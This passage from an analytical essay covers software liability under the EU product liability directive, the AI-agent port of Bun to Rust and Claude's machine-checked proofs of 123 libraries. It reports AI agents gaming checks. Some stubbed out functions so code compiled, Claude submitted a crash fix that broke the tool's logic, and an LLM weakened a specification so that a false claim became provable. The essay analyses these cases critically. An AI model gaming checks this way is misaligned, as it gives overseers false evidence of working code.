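The European Union takes the opposite approach in civil claims. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. A chart in Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists embedded and stand-alone programs, software as a service and AI systems as covered. The new rules apply only to products that go on sale or enter service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

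Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Articles 9 and 10 make this easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.

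According to Chambers and Partners' *Defective by design*, the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

Article 10 also covers claimants who, even after disclosure, face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, in particular because the product is technically complex. The court must presume the element that is too difficult to prove if the claimant shows that it is likely. The preamble says that someone suing over an AI system need not explain how the system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The defendant can rebut any of the presumptions in Article 10.

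The directive's rule is nearly the opposite of the English one. An English defendant who can't find out what went wrong inside a program is left with the presumption that it worked correctly, whereas under the directive the same difficulty can help the claimant. The directive also only governs who pays compensation, while the subpostmasters faced criminal records.

### A heater that counts one hour four times

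Suppose a company sells an app that controls electric heaters. A coding agent wrote all of the code, and no employee has read it. When the connection drops, the app sends the last command again. A customer taps "one more hour", the connection drops three times, and the heater runs for four hours and burns the floor.

The company is the manufacturer, which the directive defines as anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. The company fits this definition whether a court regards the agent as a tool or as something more like a contractor. If another firm builds the app into its heaters, that firm can be liable as well. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites the directive's preamble, which says the law should treat developers and producers of software, including AI, as manufacturers.

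It is less clear whether the customer could also sue the maker of the LLM. The LLM is a product too, but the company used it to write the app and didn't build it into the app. The customer would probably have to show that the LLM itself was unsafe and that this caused the fire damage, which would be hard when the company could have tested the code before selling it. If the app contained the LLM and used it to decide when to switch the heater off, the LLM would be a component, and its maker would be much more exposed to liability.

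To seek disclosure, the customer might start with photographs of the floor and the app's history showing four commands. The company could then have to produce the code, its test results and complaints from other customers. A list of other affected households would be equivalent to Chambers's spreadsheet. The prompts and the agent's logs would probably count as relevant too, if the company had kept them. The presumption for failing to disclose may not apply to records that don't exist. But a company without records would also find it hard to rebut a claim that its app was defective, which gives it a reason to keep the intent logs that Kohl and Carro recommend.

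It makes almost no difference that no employee wrote the code, because liability doesn't depend on carelessness. It also wouldn't help the company to say that nobody can see inside an LLM. Member states may let manufacturers escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but anyone could have found this one by switching off the Wi-Fi and watching the heater.

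The directive doesn't require anyone to understand the program, either. Understanding matters only indirectly, because a company that knows how its app works is more likely to rebut a presumption and to find the fault before a customer does.

The directive has large gaps. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not for property or data used only for work. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a subpostmaster facing a false shortfall of £24,000 would get nothing under it, and neither would the shop customer from the first section who paid full price on an order of exactly 100. They would have to rely on contract law or other national rules. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is also exempt, although a company that builds such software into a product it sells is still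 liable for the product.

### People wrote Horizon

Horizon is sometimes cited as an example of people trusting computers too much, but it is weaker evidence against code that no person wrote than it may seem. Fujitsu had engineers who could read the code, and they explained the Dalmellington and pouch faults within days of investigating them. Human authorship made an explanation possible but did not ensure that anyone would look for one or pass it on.

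For the subpostmasters, the important questions were who could see the fault records and who had to disclose them, and these would be the same if an agent had written Horizon. An agent with access to the code and the records might even have helped the defence by searching 100,000 documents for similar complaints far faster than a solicitor could, but the defence would still have needed a court order to get that access. An internal rule that a named person answers for each change would not have been enough unless that person also had to answer to people outside the organisation.

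AI-written code could still make evidence harder to find. If nobody at a company ever understood its software, there may be no emails from engineers for a court to read years later and no former employee to call as a witness. A similar problem has arisen with Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the Post Office had at first said it had no information about the system, and that campaigners had to piece together the details from people who came forward. The first Capture conviction was then on its way to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office was opposing the appeal, and the person convicted had already died.

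## The Bun port: accepting a million lines of code on the strength of tests

People wrote Horizon, and Fujitsu's engineers could read its code when they chose to. In May 2026 the software engineer Jarred Sumner accepted a port of Bun, about a million lines of code that coding agents had written and no person had read in full. He relied mainly on a large test suite, backed by reviews from other agents. This challenges step 1 of the argument, because somebody still had to establish that the new program did what the old one had done.

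Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages, and bundles files for websites. It gets more than 22 million downloads a month, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, before LLMs were useful for this, in the programming language Zig. By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and AI agents translated them into another language, Rust, between 3 and 14 May.

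Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. Most of the published figures come from Sumner, whose employer gains if the port looks successful, but outsiders can check some of them because Bun's code and change history are public.

### Why Sumner wanted Rust

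In Zig, programmers must release memory that a program no longer needs. If they forget, the program "leaks" memory and may eventually run out. If they release it too early, the program may keep using memory that now holds something else, which can crash it or open a security hole. Bun was especially prone to these mistakes because its JavaScript engine manages memory automatically, while the Zig code around it did not. Sumner lists 13 bugs that the team fixed in the last Zig version, nearly all of them memory errors, and calls the list a small sample.

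Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that contain memory errors. But the team would never have ported Bun by hand, because Sumner estimated that it would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no new features or fixes in the meantime.

Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a line-by-line translation of the Zig, so that anyone who understood the old code would understand the new code. In Naur's terms, the team wanted to replace the program text and keep its theory of the program. Sumner could also reuse Bun's test suite, because the port was meant to behave the same way and the tests are TypeScript programs, which work whatever language Bun is written in.

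### From a porting guide to a passing suite

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long the memory for each field of every data structure had to last. Other agents reviewed the results for conflicts, and Sumner read the results too.

The next step was a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust and two others checked it against the Zig and the guide. These reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent applied their corrections.

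Sumner then ran this loop on all the files. The whole port used about 50 "workflows", scripts that hand out tasks to agents and collect the results, with up to 64 agents working at once. Within two minutes, agents sharing a copy of the code were running commands that disrupted each other's work, so Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands. At their fastest the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

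Once the agents had sorted the code into about 100 packages, the compiler reported some 16,000 errors. Another workflow divided these among the agents, with the same arrangement of writers and reviewers. Some agents removed the errors by stubbing out the functions that contained them, or replacing their working code with placeholders. The code then compiled but no longer did its job. Agents also began to write long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and reports that both habits stopped within a few hours.

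The tests came last. Agents took each failing test, proposed a fix and had it reviewed. After the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. By 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner gives counts for three of them:

| Platform | Assertions | Tests | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13) | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
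| macOS 14 | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows 2019 | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

An assertion here is one comparison of an actual result with the expected result. Sumner says that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and that he checked by hand that the tests were actually running. He then tried some commands himself and merged the port.

At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the work up to that point cost around $165,000. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, objects that this figure leaves out the machines that ran the tests and all the work since. He estimates that the total would approach $800,000 by late July if the work still cost $10,000 a day.

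### What Sumner read

The change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need nearly twelve days to finish, slightly longer than the whole port took.

Sumner spent most of the eleven days watching the workflows and reading their output for problems. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and the Rust, and he read "a lot of the code" next to the original. When he found a mistake, he usually changed the agents' instructions and had them redo the work.

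So Sumner mostly checked the process and only sampled the resulting code. Whether agents' reviews may replace a person's is partly a matter of company policy, but here they did find serious faults. In one case, the Rust code called an outside library to close a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. The library doesn't close the pipe immediately, so it keeps the pipe's memory address for later, but Rust released that memory as soon as the request had been made. The library would then have used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe and released it a second time. The code compiled, and a reviewing agent found the fault from the code alone.

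### Two regressions that the tests missed

By July the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Sumner writes that most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different.

One of them involved a check inside Bun's own code. Programmers often add a line that stops the program if something they take for granted turns out to be false. They also usually make two versions of a program: a debug build for their own use, with extra checks, and a faster release build for users. Stripped of detail, the Zig line and its Rust translation were:

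```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected)           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)   // Rust
```

Bun's development server updates a web page in the browser whenever the developer edits a file. To do this, it keeps a record of the files involved. The function `insertStale` adds a file to the record and returns its position. The line then compares that position with the expected one.

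In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates the code inside the brackets before calling it. That code calls `insert_stale`, which adds the file in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler expands into other code. In a release build it expands into nothing, so the call to `insert_stale` disappears along with the check. The file is never added, and this broke live updating for some projects that used React, a library for building web pages.

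Debug builds worked, so only a test on a release build could have exposed the bug, and only if it used React on a certain kind of page and changed a file in a way that needed the missing record. Every test passed, so none can have done all of this on a release build. Two reviewing agents had also checked the line. A person who knew both languages well might have spotted the bug, but would have had to reach that line among a million others.

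The second regression came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. Bun keeps a list of the file names in a project, and when the list is full, it puts further names in overflow blocks. Each block held 2,048 names in the Zig version but 64 in the Rust version, where a comment described the number as a "stand-in" until a later phase of the port.

Sumner says that this cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272. The figures fit a main list of 8,192 names followed by 4,095 overflow blocks:

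$$8{,}192 + 4{,}095 \times 2{,}048 = 8{,}394{,}752 \qquad 8{,}192 + 4{,}095 \times 64 = 270{,}272$$

Some real projects reached the lower limit and triggered an older bug. The Zig code had an off-by-one error at the end of the list of blocks, and the agents had copied it. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end of the list, but only in a project with more than eight million names. Rust checks for this, so the port stopped instead.

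A test could have caught the regression only by loading more than 270,272 file names, and evidently none did. But anyone who searched the code for the word "stand-in" would have found it.

### How much a passing test establishes

These gaps are not due to laziness. Even a tiny function can have too many possible inputs to test. A function that takes two whole numbers of 32 bits each has $2^{32}$ possible values for each number, so there are $2^{64}$ pairs, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take

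$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^9 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 585 \text{ years.}$$

Only a proof could cover every pair in a reasonable time. Testers have to choose a sample, and statistics can say how much the sample tells them. If a function gives a wrong result on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ independent random tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$:

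$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A million random tests without a failure therefore justify 95% confidence that the function fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in a million. If users call the function a billion times a day, they could still see up to 3,000 failures in that time. Testers would need three billion tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a billion.

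The bound also holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in real use. If a function fails only when its two inputs are equal, a random pair of 32-bit numbers will expose the fault about once in 4.3 billion tries, but users may compare equal numbers often. The discount at exactly 100 is a fault of this sort, since few random order totals would be exactly 100 but many customers might aim for that total.

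The formula doesn't apply to Bun's 1.4 million assertions, so they don't establish that at most about 2 in a million operations fail. Developers chose the tests, and many assertions check the same feature. The faults also didn't occur at a steady rate. The file-name fault affected every project that exceeded the limit and no small ones. Well-chosen tests can be much more informative than random ones because developers can aim them at boundaries and at bugs users have reported, but there is no simple formula for how much more.

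The formula also assumes that nobody adjusted the code to fit the tests, but Sumner's agents worked on each failing test until it passed. Because they stopped only when every test passed, their perfect score is weaker evidence than one on tests they had never seen. In the grid puzzles from the first section, many programs reproduced every worked example and still missed the intended rule. Bun's agents were in a better position because they had the Zig code to translate and didn't have to guess a rule from examples.

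### Passing the check without doing the task

The stubbed-out functions were a crude version of this problem. Sumner wanted working code that compiled, and some agents delivered code that compiled.

Trail of Bits describes a subtler example. A developer was using Vendetect, a tool that looks for code copied from one project into another, and it crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, rewrote it, and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The rewrite stopped the crash but broke Vendetect's logic, so it produced no output. The crash was actually caused by two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the developer's Mac treated as the same. Vendetect's existing tests helped here because they failed on the new code, while someone who checked only for the crash would have accepted it.

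Even if agents rarely cheat like this, the cases add up in a large project. The port took about 6,500 separate changes. If agents had cheated on, say, 4% of them, the reviewers would have had about 260 cases to catch.

Bun had some protection against cheating. Its test suite already existed, and Sumner made sure the tests were running. The agents that reviewed the code never saw the reasoning of the agents that wrote it, so that reasoning couldn't bias their reviews. But the reviewers were also Claude, so they may have shared some of the writing agents' blind spots.

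### Is this any different from trusting a compiler?

Hardly anyone reads the machine code that a compiler produces, and software still works. At an industry conference in 2025, Trail of Bits repeatedly heard people compare AI-written code to this machine code and predict that developers would soon stop looking at code altogether.

The comparison overlooks that compiler writers set out to preserve the meaning of every program and treat any change of meaning as a bug. An LLM comes with no such guarantee. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of 2025 to translate a small C function that adds one to a whole number into Python. All three produced `return n + 1`, exactly as in the C. But C doesn't define what happens when someone adds one to the largest number that fits. The program might wrap around to a negative number or crash, whereas Python produces a bigger number. None of their answers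 included a warning about this difference.

Like the `debug_assert!` error, this one occurs because similar text has different meanings in the two languages. The example is slightly unfair, because many human translators would write the same line. Trail of Bits concedes that nobody could translate the function exactly without knowing what its programmer expected at the limit.

An LLM may give different code for the same request, but this matters less for a port, which happens only once. The Rust code stayed the same after the agents wrote it, so the team could test that exact code. The more important difference is the evidence behind each translation.

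A popular compiler translates millions of programs by the same rules, so its errors tend to show up in somebody's program, and fixing an error once fixes it for everyone. The agents translated only Bun, so people have to establish the quality of the translation from that one program.

Sumner's method narrowed this difference. The porting guide supplied rules, and when the agents repeated a mistake, Sumner corrected the instructions, much as a compiler's developers would correct the compiler. But an agent can depart from its instructions, as some did when they stubbed out functions.

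Compilers don't preserve everything either. Code that handles secret keys should take the same time whatever the key is, because attackers can learn about the key from differences in timing. Most programming languages have no way to express this requirement, and Trail of Bits says that until very recently there was no good way to make a compiler preserve it.

### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied the day after Sumner's post in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks how a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley is not neutral, since he had long thought Bun's code was poor and he blames its bugs on the team's haste, but his objection doesn't depend on those views.

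Part of the answer is that the tests for a port only have to show that the new program behaves like the old one. If the tests missed a bug in the Zig code and the agents copied it, users are no worse off. But the same gaps in the tests could also hide new bugs, and the 19 regressions show that they sometimes did.

Sumner didn't rely on the tests alone. Many of the bugs the tests had missed were memory errors, and Rust's compiler checks all the code for these, including parts that no test runs. One old bug leaked about 3 MB every time a program used Bun to bundle a project. After 2,000 builds, the last Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB.

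The compiler doesn't catch every mistake. Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe`, which allows operations that the compiler can't check. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 such blocks and found that most could be removed. In July they made up about 4% of the Rust code, and most were single lines that dealt with C or C++. Mistakes in these blocks can also affect code outside them. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a short summary of a bug report from May, describes a function that could leave ordinary Rust code pointing at memory that was no longer valid. The compiler didn't catch the faulty pipe closure either.

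After the merge, the team also fuzzed all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, around the clock. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see whether it breaks. By July the parsers had run 100 billion times, which led to around 15 pull requests with fixes. Fuzzing therefore found faults that more than a million assertions had missed, although Sumner doesn't say how many the port introduced and how many were already in the Zig code.

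Sumner says the team had already been fuzzing other parts of the Zig version. Kelley disputes this and writes that the whole Bun team had told Zig's developers it wasn't fuzzing anything. The dispute concerns the old code and doesn't affect the results for the new parsers.

Kelley is right that the test suite alone would have been a poor reason to accept the port. But the compiler and the fuzzer mostly find crashes and memory errors. To check whether Bun's features still behaved as before, Sumner had the tests, the reviewing agents and his own partial reading of the code, and the `debug_assert!` mistake got past all of them.

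### After the release

Most users did not get the Rust version when it was merged in May. Claude Code switched to it in mid-June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tested a preview against two faults it had found in the Zig version. One was a memory leak that passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds of a test. The Rust version ran 4,096 rounds and peaked at roughly 118 MiB. The other fault, in which database connections froze after a restart, was also gone. The evidence is useful because Prisma had its own reasons to care about the result, though it covers only two faults.

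The general release took longer than Sumner had promised. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists a series of missed dates, starting with 7 July. Lockwood found 2,475 open pull requests from Bun's bot account on 27 July, almost twice as many as on 9 July. By mid-August Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests in all, and quoted Sumner as saying that most now "come from Claude prompting Claude". A large backlog doesn't show that the code is bad. The port kept the old structure so that the team would still understand Bun, but that benefit will fade if agents keep changing the code faster than people can follow.

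Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August. The release announcement, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), reports fixes for over 2,900 issues and 1,517 more passing tests from the suite of Node.js, the program Bun aims to replace. It also reports large memory savings, but not all of them come from Rust. It attributes part to a change in how the JavaScript engine obtains memory, which supports Kelley's complaint that Sumner's case for Rust included improvements unrelated to the language.

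Among the smaller releases that followed, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) fixed 202 issues in September and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) fixed another 166 in October. These totals don't measure the port's quality, because they don't separate its mistakes from old bugs and missing features. *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a post on the Japanese blog エンジニアノート, records four problems its author had when upgrading two small projects, including a missing function and a stricter reading of configuration files. Some or all of these changes were probably deliberate.

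Companies have kept adopting the new version. Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other firms, previously used Bun for its customers' code and Node.js for its own. It now offers a version in which both run on Bun 1.4.4, according to *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026). So far the record looks good for a program of this size, with no sign of the disaster that some critics expected. But the evidence comes largely from Bun's owner and from companies that chose to switch.

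Not every project could carry out a port like Bun's. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating it would take a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. A port also starts with a working program that shows what the new one should do. Someone who asks agents for a new program has no existing program to check it against, and has to write the tests from a specification that may be as vague as "over 100".

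Bun's team has since tested new code more directly against an existing program. In October it added a tool, ported from Microsoft's checker, that checks TypeScript code for errors. The tool passed all 51,210 official tests, but Sumner wrote that for something so complex, "conformance tests aren't enough". The team therefore ran both checkers on 72 open-source projects that it had deliberately misconfigured, and compared the output. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code. Microsoft's checker supplied the expected errors, so nobody had to write them down in advance.

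## Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries: what a proof settles and what it does not

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input to a program. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification start-up, used Claude to write such proofs for existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The method doesn't depend on who wrote a program, so it also applies to code written by AI agents.

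### From a random test to a theorem

All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. To fuzz a library, developers write an entry point, a small test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that reads XML, a format for structured documents, the entry point would treat the bytes as an XML document. The fuzzer only checks for crashes and similar failures, so developers don't need to specify the correct output for each input.

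The proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). To turn a fuzz test into a theorem, Anthropic in effect replaced "the inputs we tried" with "every input under 64 MB":

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ with } |x| < 64\text{ MB}, \quad P(x) \text{ exits normally}$$

Here $P$ is the compiled test program together with the library code it uses. Exiting normally means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion. Bun's parsers went through 100 billion fuzzing runs, a 12-digit number, while the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

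A proof can cover them all because it is about the code and not about one input after another. Suppose a program reads a block of `n` bytes, which sit at positions 0 to `n - 1`:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    read buffer[i]
    i = i + 1
```

To rule out reading past the end of the block, the prover looks for a fact that holds every time the program reaches the `while` line. Here, the fact is that `i` is between 0 and `n`. That is true at the start, when `i` is 0. If it is true before one pass through the loop, it is still true afterwards, because the program enters the loop only when `i` is less than `n` and then adds 1. Whenever the program reads a byte, `i` is at least 0 and less than `n`, so the byte is inside the block. The same argument works for a block of any size, whether three bytes or 60 million.

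If the programmer had written `i <= n`, the program could enter the loop with `i` equal to `n` and read a position that doesn't exist. The proof would fail at this step, which shows the prover where to look for the bug.

During the work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian trade report. One was a flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML, where certain inputs made the program overrun a block of memory. It is now publicly registered as CVE-2026-56132. Others were logic errors. The total shows that years of random testing had left many bugs behind, but not how many of them were dangerous.

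The figure of 239 counts only the entry points where Claude succeeded, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds. Anthropic has also released specifications for some targets that Claude could not prove. In other cases Claude had to repair the code first, so the proof covers only the repaired version, and the old version still has the bug.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

Developers write most libraries of this kind in languages such as C, but Claude's proofs are about the processor instructions that a compiler produces from that code. A proof about the C code would apply to the running program only if the compiler had translated it correctly. C also leaves some cases undefined, such as adding one to the largest value a signed integer can hold, whereas the compiled instructions always do something definite.

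*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the same reason for working on compiled programs and adds that one method can then handle many compilers and programming languages. OpenNET points out that nobody has to rewrite old code in a language designed for proofs.

Anthropic chose RISC-V, an openly published set of processor instructions. Leip writes that x86 instructions are notably harder to describe in logic, but that far more machines in use run them. If someone compiles one of the 123 libraries for x86, the result is a different list of instructions, which the theorem doesn't cover. They still benefit from the bugs Claude fixed in the source code, because those fixes carry over to every processor.

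Similar proofs may soon be possible for the more common processors. On 30 October Leip's team published a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86. In November *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described proofs by Google DeepMind's agents about Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. They show that the unmodified machine code for 64-bit Arm processors provides key security properties, such as authentication.

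### What the checker does and what people still have to trust

Claude wrote its proofs in Rocq, a program for writing formal proofs. Rocq's core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Whether Claude reasoned well or guessed doesn't affect the check. Kleppmann considers writing proofs one of the best uses for LLMs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent just has to try again.

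The machine-checked proofs are the best reply so far to step 3 of the argument, the claim that LLM-written code comes from a process nobody can inspect. The kernel checks the result, so nobody has to inspect the process Claude used to produce it. But the theorem is only as good as the assumptions the kernel does not check.

The kernel could have a bug. This is the smallest worry, because the kernel is short, many people rely on it, and Kleppmann notes that such checkers have themselves been verified.

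The description of the machine is a bigger assumption. Rocq has no access to a real processor, so Anthropic had to describe in logic how RISC-V instructions and Linux behave. The description assumes that the program has one thread (it does one thing at a time), has a fixed amount of memory, and contains all the library code it needs from the start. According to OpenNET, this leaves out faults that arise when several threads run at once, faults in code that a program loads while running, and misbehaving hardware. A busy web server uses many threads, so a library with a valid proof could still crash there.

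Finally, people have to trust the specification, which in this project is the requirement that the program exits normally.

A smaller project shows how faults can get in through the last two openings. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses data in the common zlib format, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker much like Rocq's. The developer behind kirancodes.me then tested it with Claude's help and found no memory errors in the proved code in 105 million runs, according to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026). The tests did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker disable the program, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs and that the proofs had assumed was correct.

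Proofs about complete compiled programs close part of this gap, because the theorem also covers the supporting code inside the program. They don't help with a missing specification.

Anthropic has invited outsiders to check its work and has published some of the proofs, along with components that people have to trust. Other researchers have begun to use them. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifying the environment a program runs in, thanks Anthropic and Theorem for publishing the proofs and offers its own test set-ups as challenges for others.

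### Twenty person-years and a few weeks

The usual yardstick for formal verification is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is roughly 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of C, which explains why hardly anyone verified ordinary software.

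Anthropic said its project took a few weeks, EconoTimes reports. Jason Gross of Theorem, also listed as a researcher on Anthropic's page, told VentureBeat that engineers with doctorates used to write such proofs and that AI now writes all of them. The change has been quick. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early report on Claude Code, an expert was surprised by how many proof steps the tool could complete alone, but still had to act as its project manager.

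The comparison with seL4 makes the newer work look stronger than it is, though, because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input. Most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways. Horizon's Dalmellington fault recorded £24,000 too much without crashing, so even a valid proof that Horizon always exits normally would not have protected subpostmasters from it.

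Two smaller parts of Anthropic's project come closer to seL4. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows Python's rules.

Python has no official set of logical rules to prove things against, so the team used testing to check that the rules in the proof match what Python does. OpenNET reports that the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining programs, about 850, turned out to be known edge cases.

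### Proofs that nobody reads

OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, and about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. At a line a second, the proof for that one program would take a week of nonstop reading. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a total of a billion lines. With either total, nobody will read all the proofs, and nobody has to, because a machine checks them.

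This refutes one version of the argument. Step 1 requires someone to establish that a program does what people need. If the specification is right, a proof can establish this even if nobody understands the program or the proof. Sumner still read samples of Bun's code, but if there were a proof, doing so would add nothing on the points the theorem covers.

A proof helps only a little with Step 2, explaining why a program behaves as it does. If a customer reports that a verified library crashed, engineers can focus on whatever the theorem left out, such as threads or hardware. But 600,000 lines of proof do not explain why a library keeps its data in one large table instead of several small ones.

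Naur's compiler shows why this could matter. Later additions made its design useless, but an agent might have proved each of them correct. Proof checkers accept clumsy code as readily as elegant code, so they don't prevent this kind of decay. They do make it less dangerous. If the team can ask for a new proof after each change, it can find out whether the change broke anything the specification covers, even when nobody understands the design any more.

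Mathematicians face a similar question about proofs they can't read. Claude recently spent 11 days writing a complete, 13-million-line machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In its account of the work, Anthropic says that formal proofs should not replace explanations people can understand, but may be the only way to keep up with the amount of mathematics AI produces.

But mathematicians have an advantage over software developers here. Fermat's statement fits on one line, and people have agreed on what it means for centuries. A separate tool confirmed that the statement Claude proved is the same as the one in Lean's main mathematics library. For most software, nobody has written such a statement, and a good one may be long. DeepMind's 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is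 only 0.4% of the proof, but three times as long as the C code of seL4.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification has become the bottleneck because proofs are now easy to produce. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with specification, but their argument is strong regardless. They say a valid proof can mislead in two ways.

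A proof may be about the wrong program. An agent often writes a simplified model of the code and proves properties of the model instead. Tolmach and Klaus cite researchers who asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude produced more or less the textbook version of the method that Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Across leading LLMs, models of this kind scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code. Anthropic avoided most of this problem by proving properties of the compiled program.

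The other is that the specification may not express what people want. Sorting is the standard example. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this specification: the output is in order, meaning that no number is smaller than the one before it. Here is a program that meets it:

```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

An empty list has no numbers out of order, and the specification does not require the output to be related to the input. The program therefore meets the specification on every input, and a checker would accept the proof.

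One can repair the specification by also requiring each number to appear equally often in the input and output. Requiring only that every number in one list also appear in the other would let a program turn `[3, 1, 3]` into `[1, 3]` and lose a 3. With equal counts and the sorting requirement, the only output allowed for this input is `[1, 3, 3]`.

That specification determines the result for numbers, but a shop might want to sort its orders by date. If two orders came in on the same day, the specification allows them in either order, and the shop may want the earlier one first. The specification doesn't limit the running time either. A program that tried every possible arrangement of the list until it found one in order would still be correct, even though 20 items have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements and trying them at a billion a second could take 77 years.

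The theorem about the 123 libraries has the same weakness in principle, because a program that stops as soon as it starts would satisfy it by exiting normally on every input. The libraries already did useful work before Claude worked on them, so the proofs are far from trivial. But where Claude changed the code to make a proof possible, the theorem alone couldn't show that the library still did its job. Some of Bun's agents removed compiler errors by stubbing out functions. Doing that here would also remove crashes, and the library's ordinary tests would have to catch it.

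Agents may even write weak specifications without being asked to. Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement when the proof gets difficult. In their example from mathematics, researchers gave an LLM the deliberately false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct value is $9 \times 5 = 45$. When the LLM translated the claim into logic, it added the assumption that $x$ is a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

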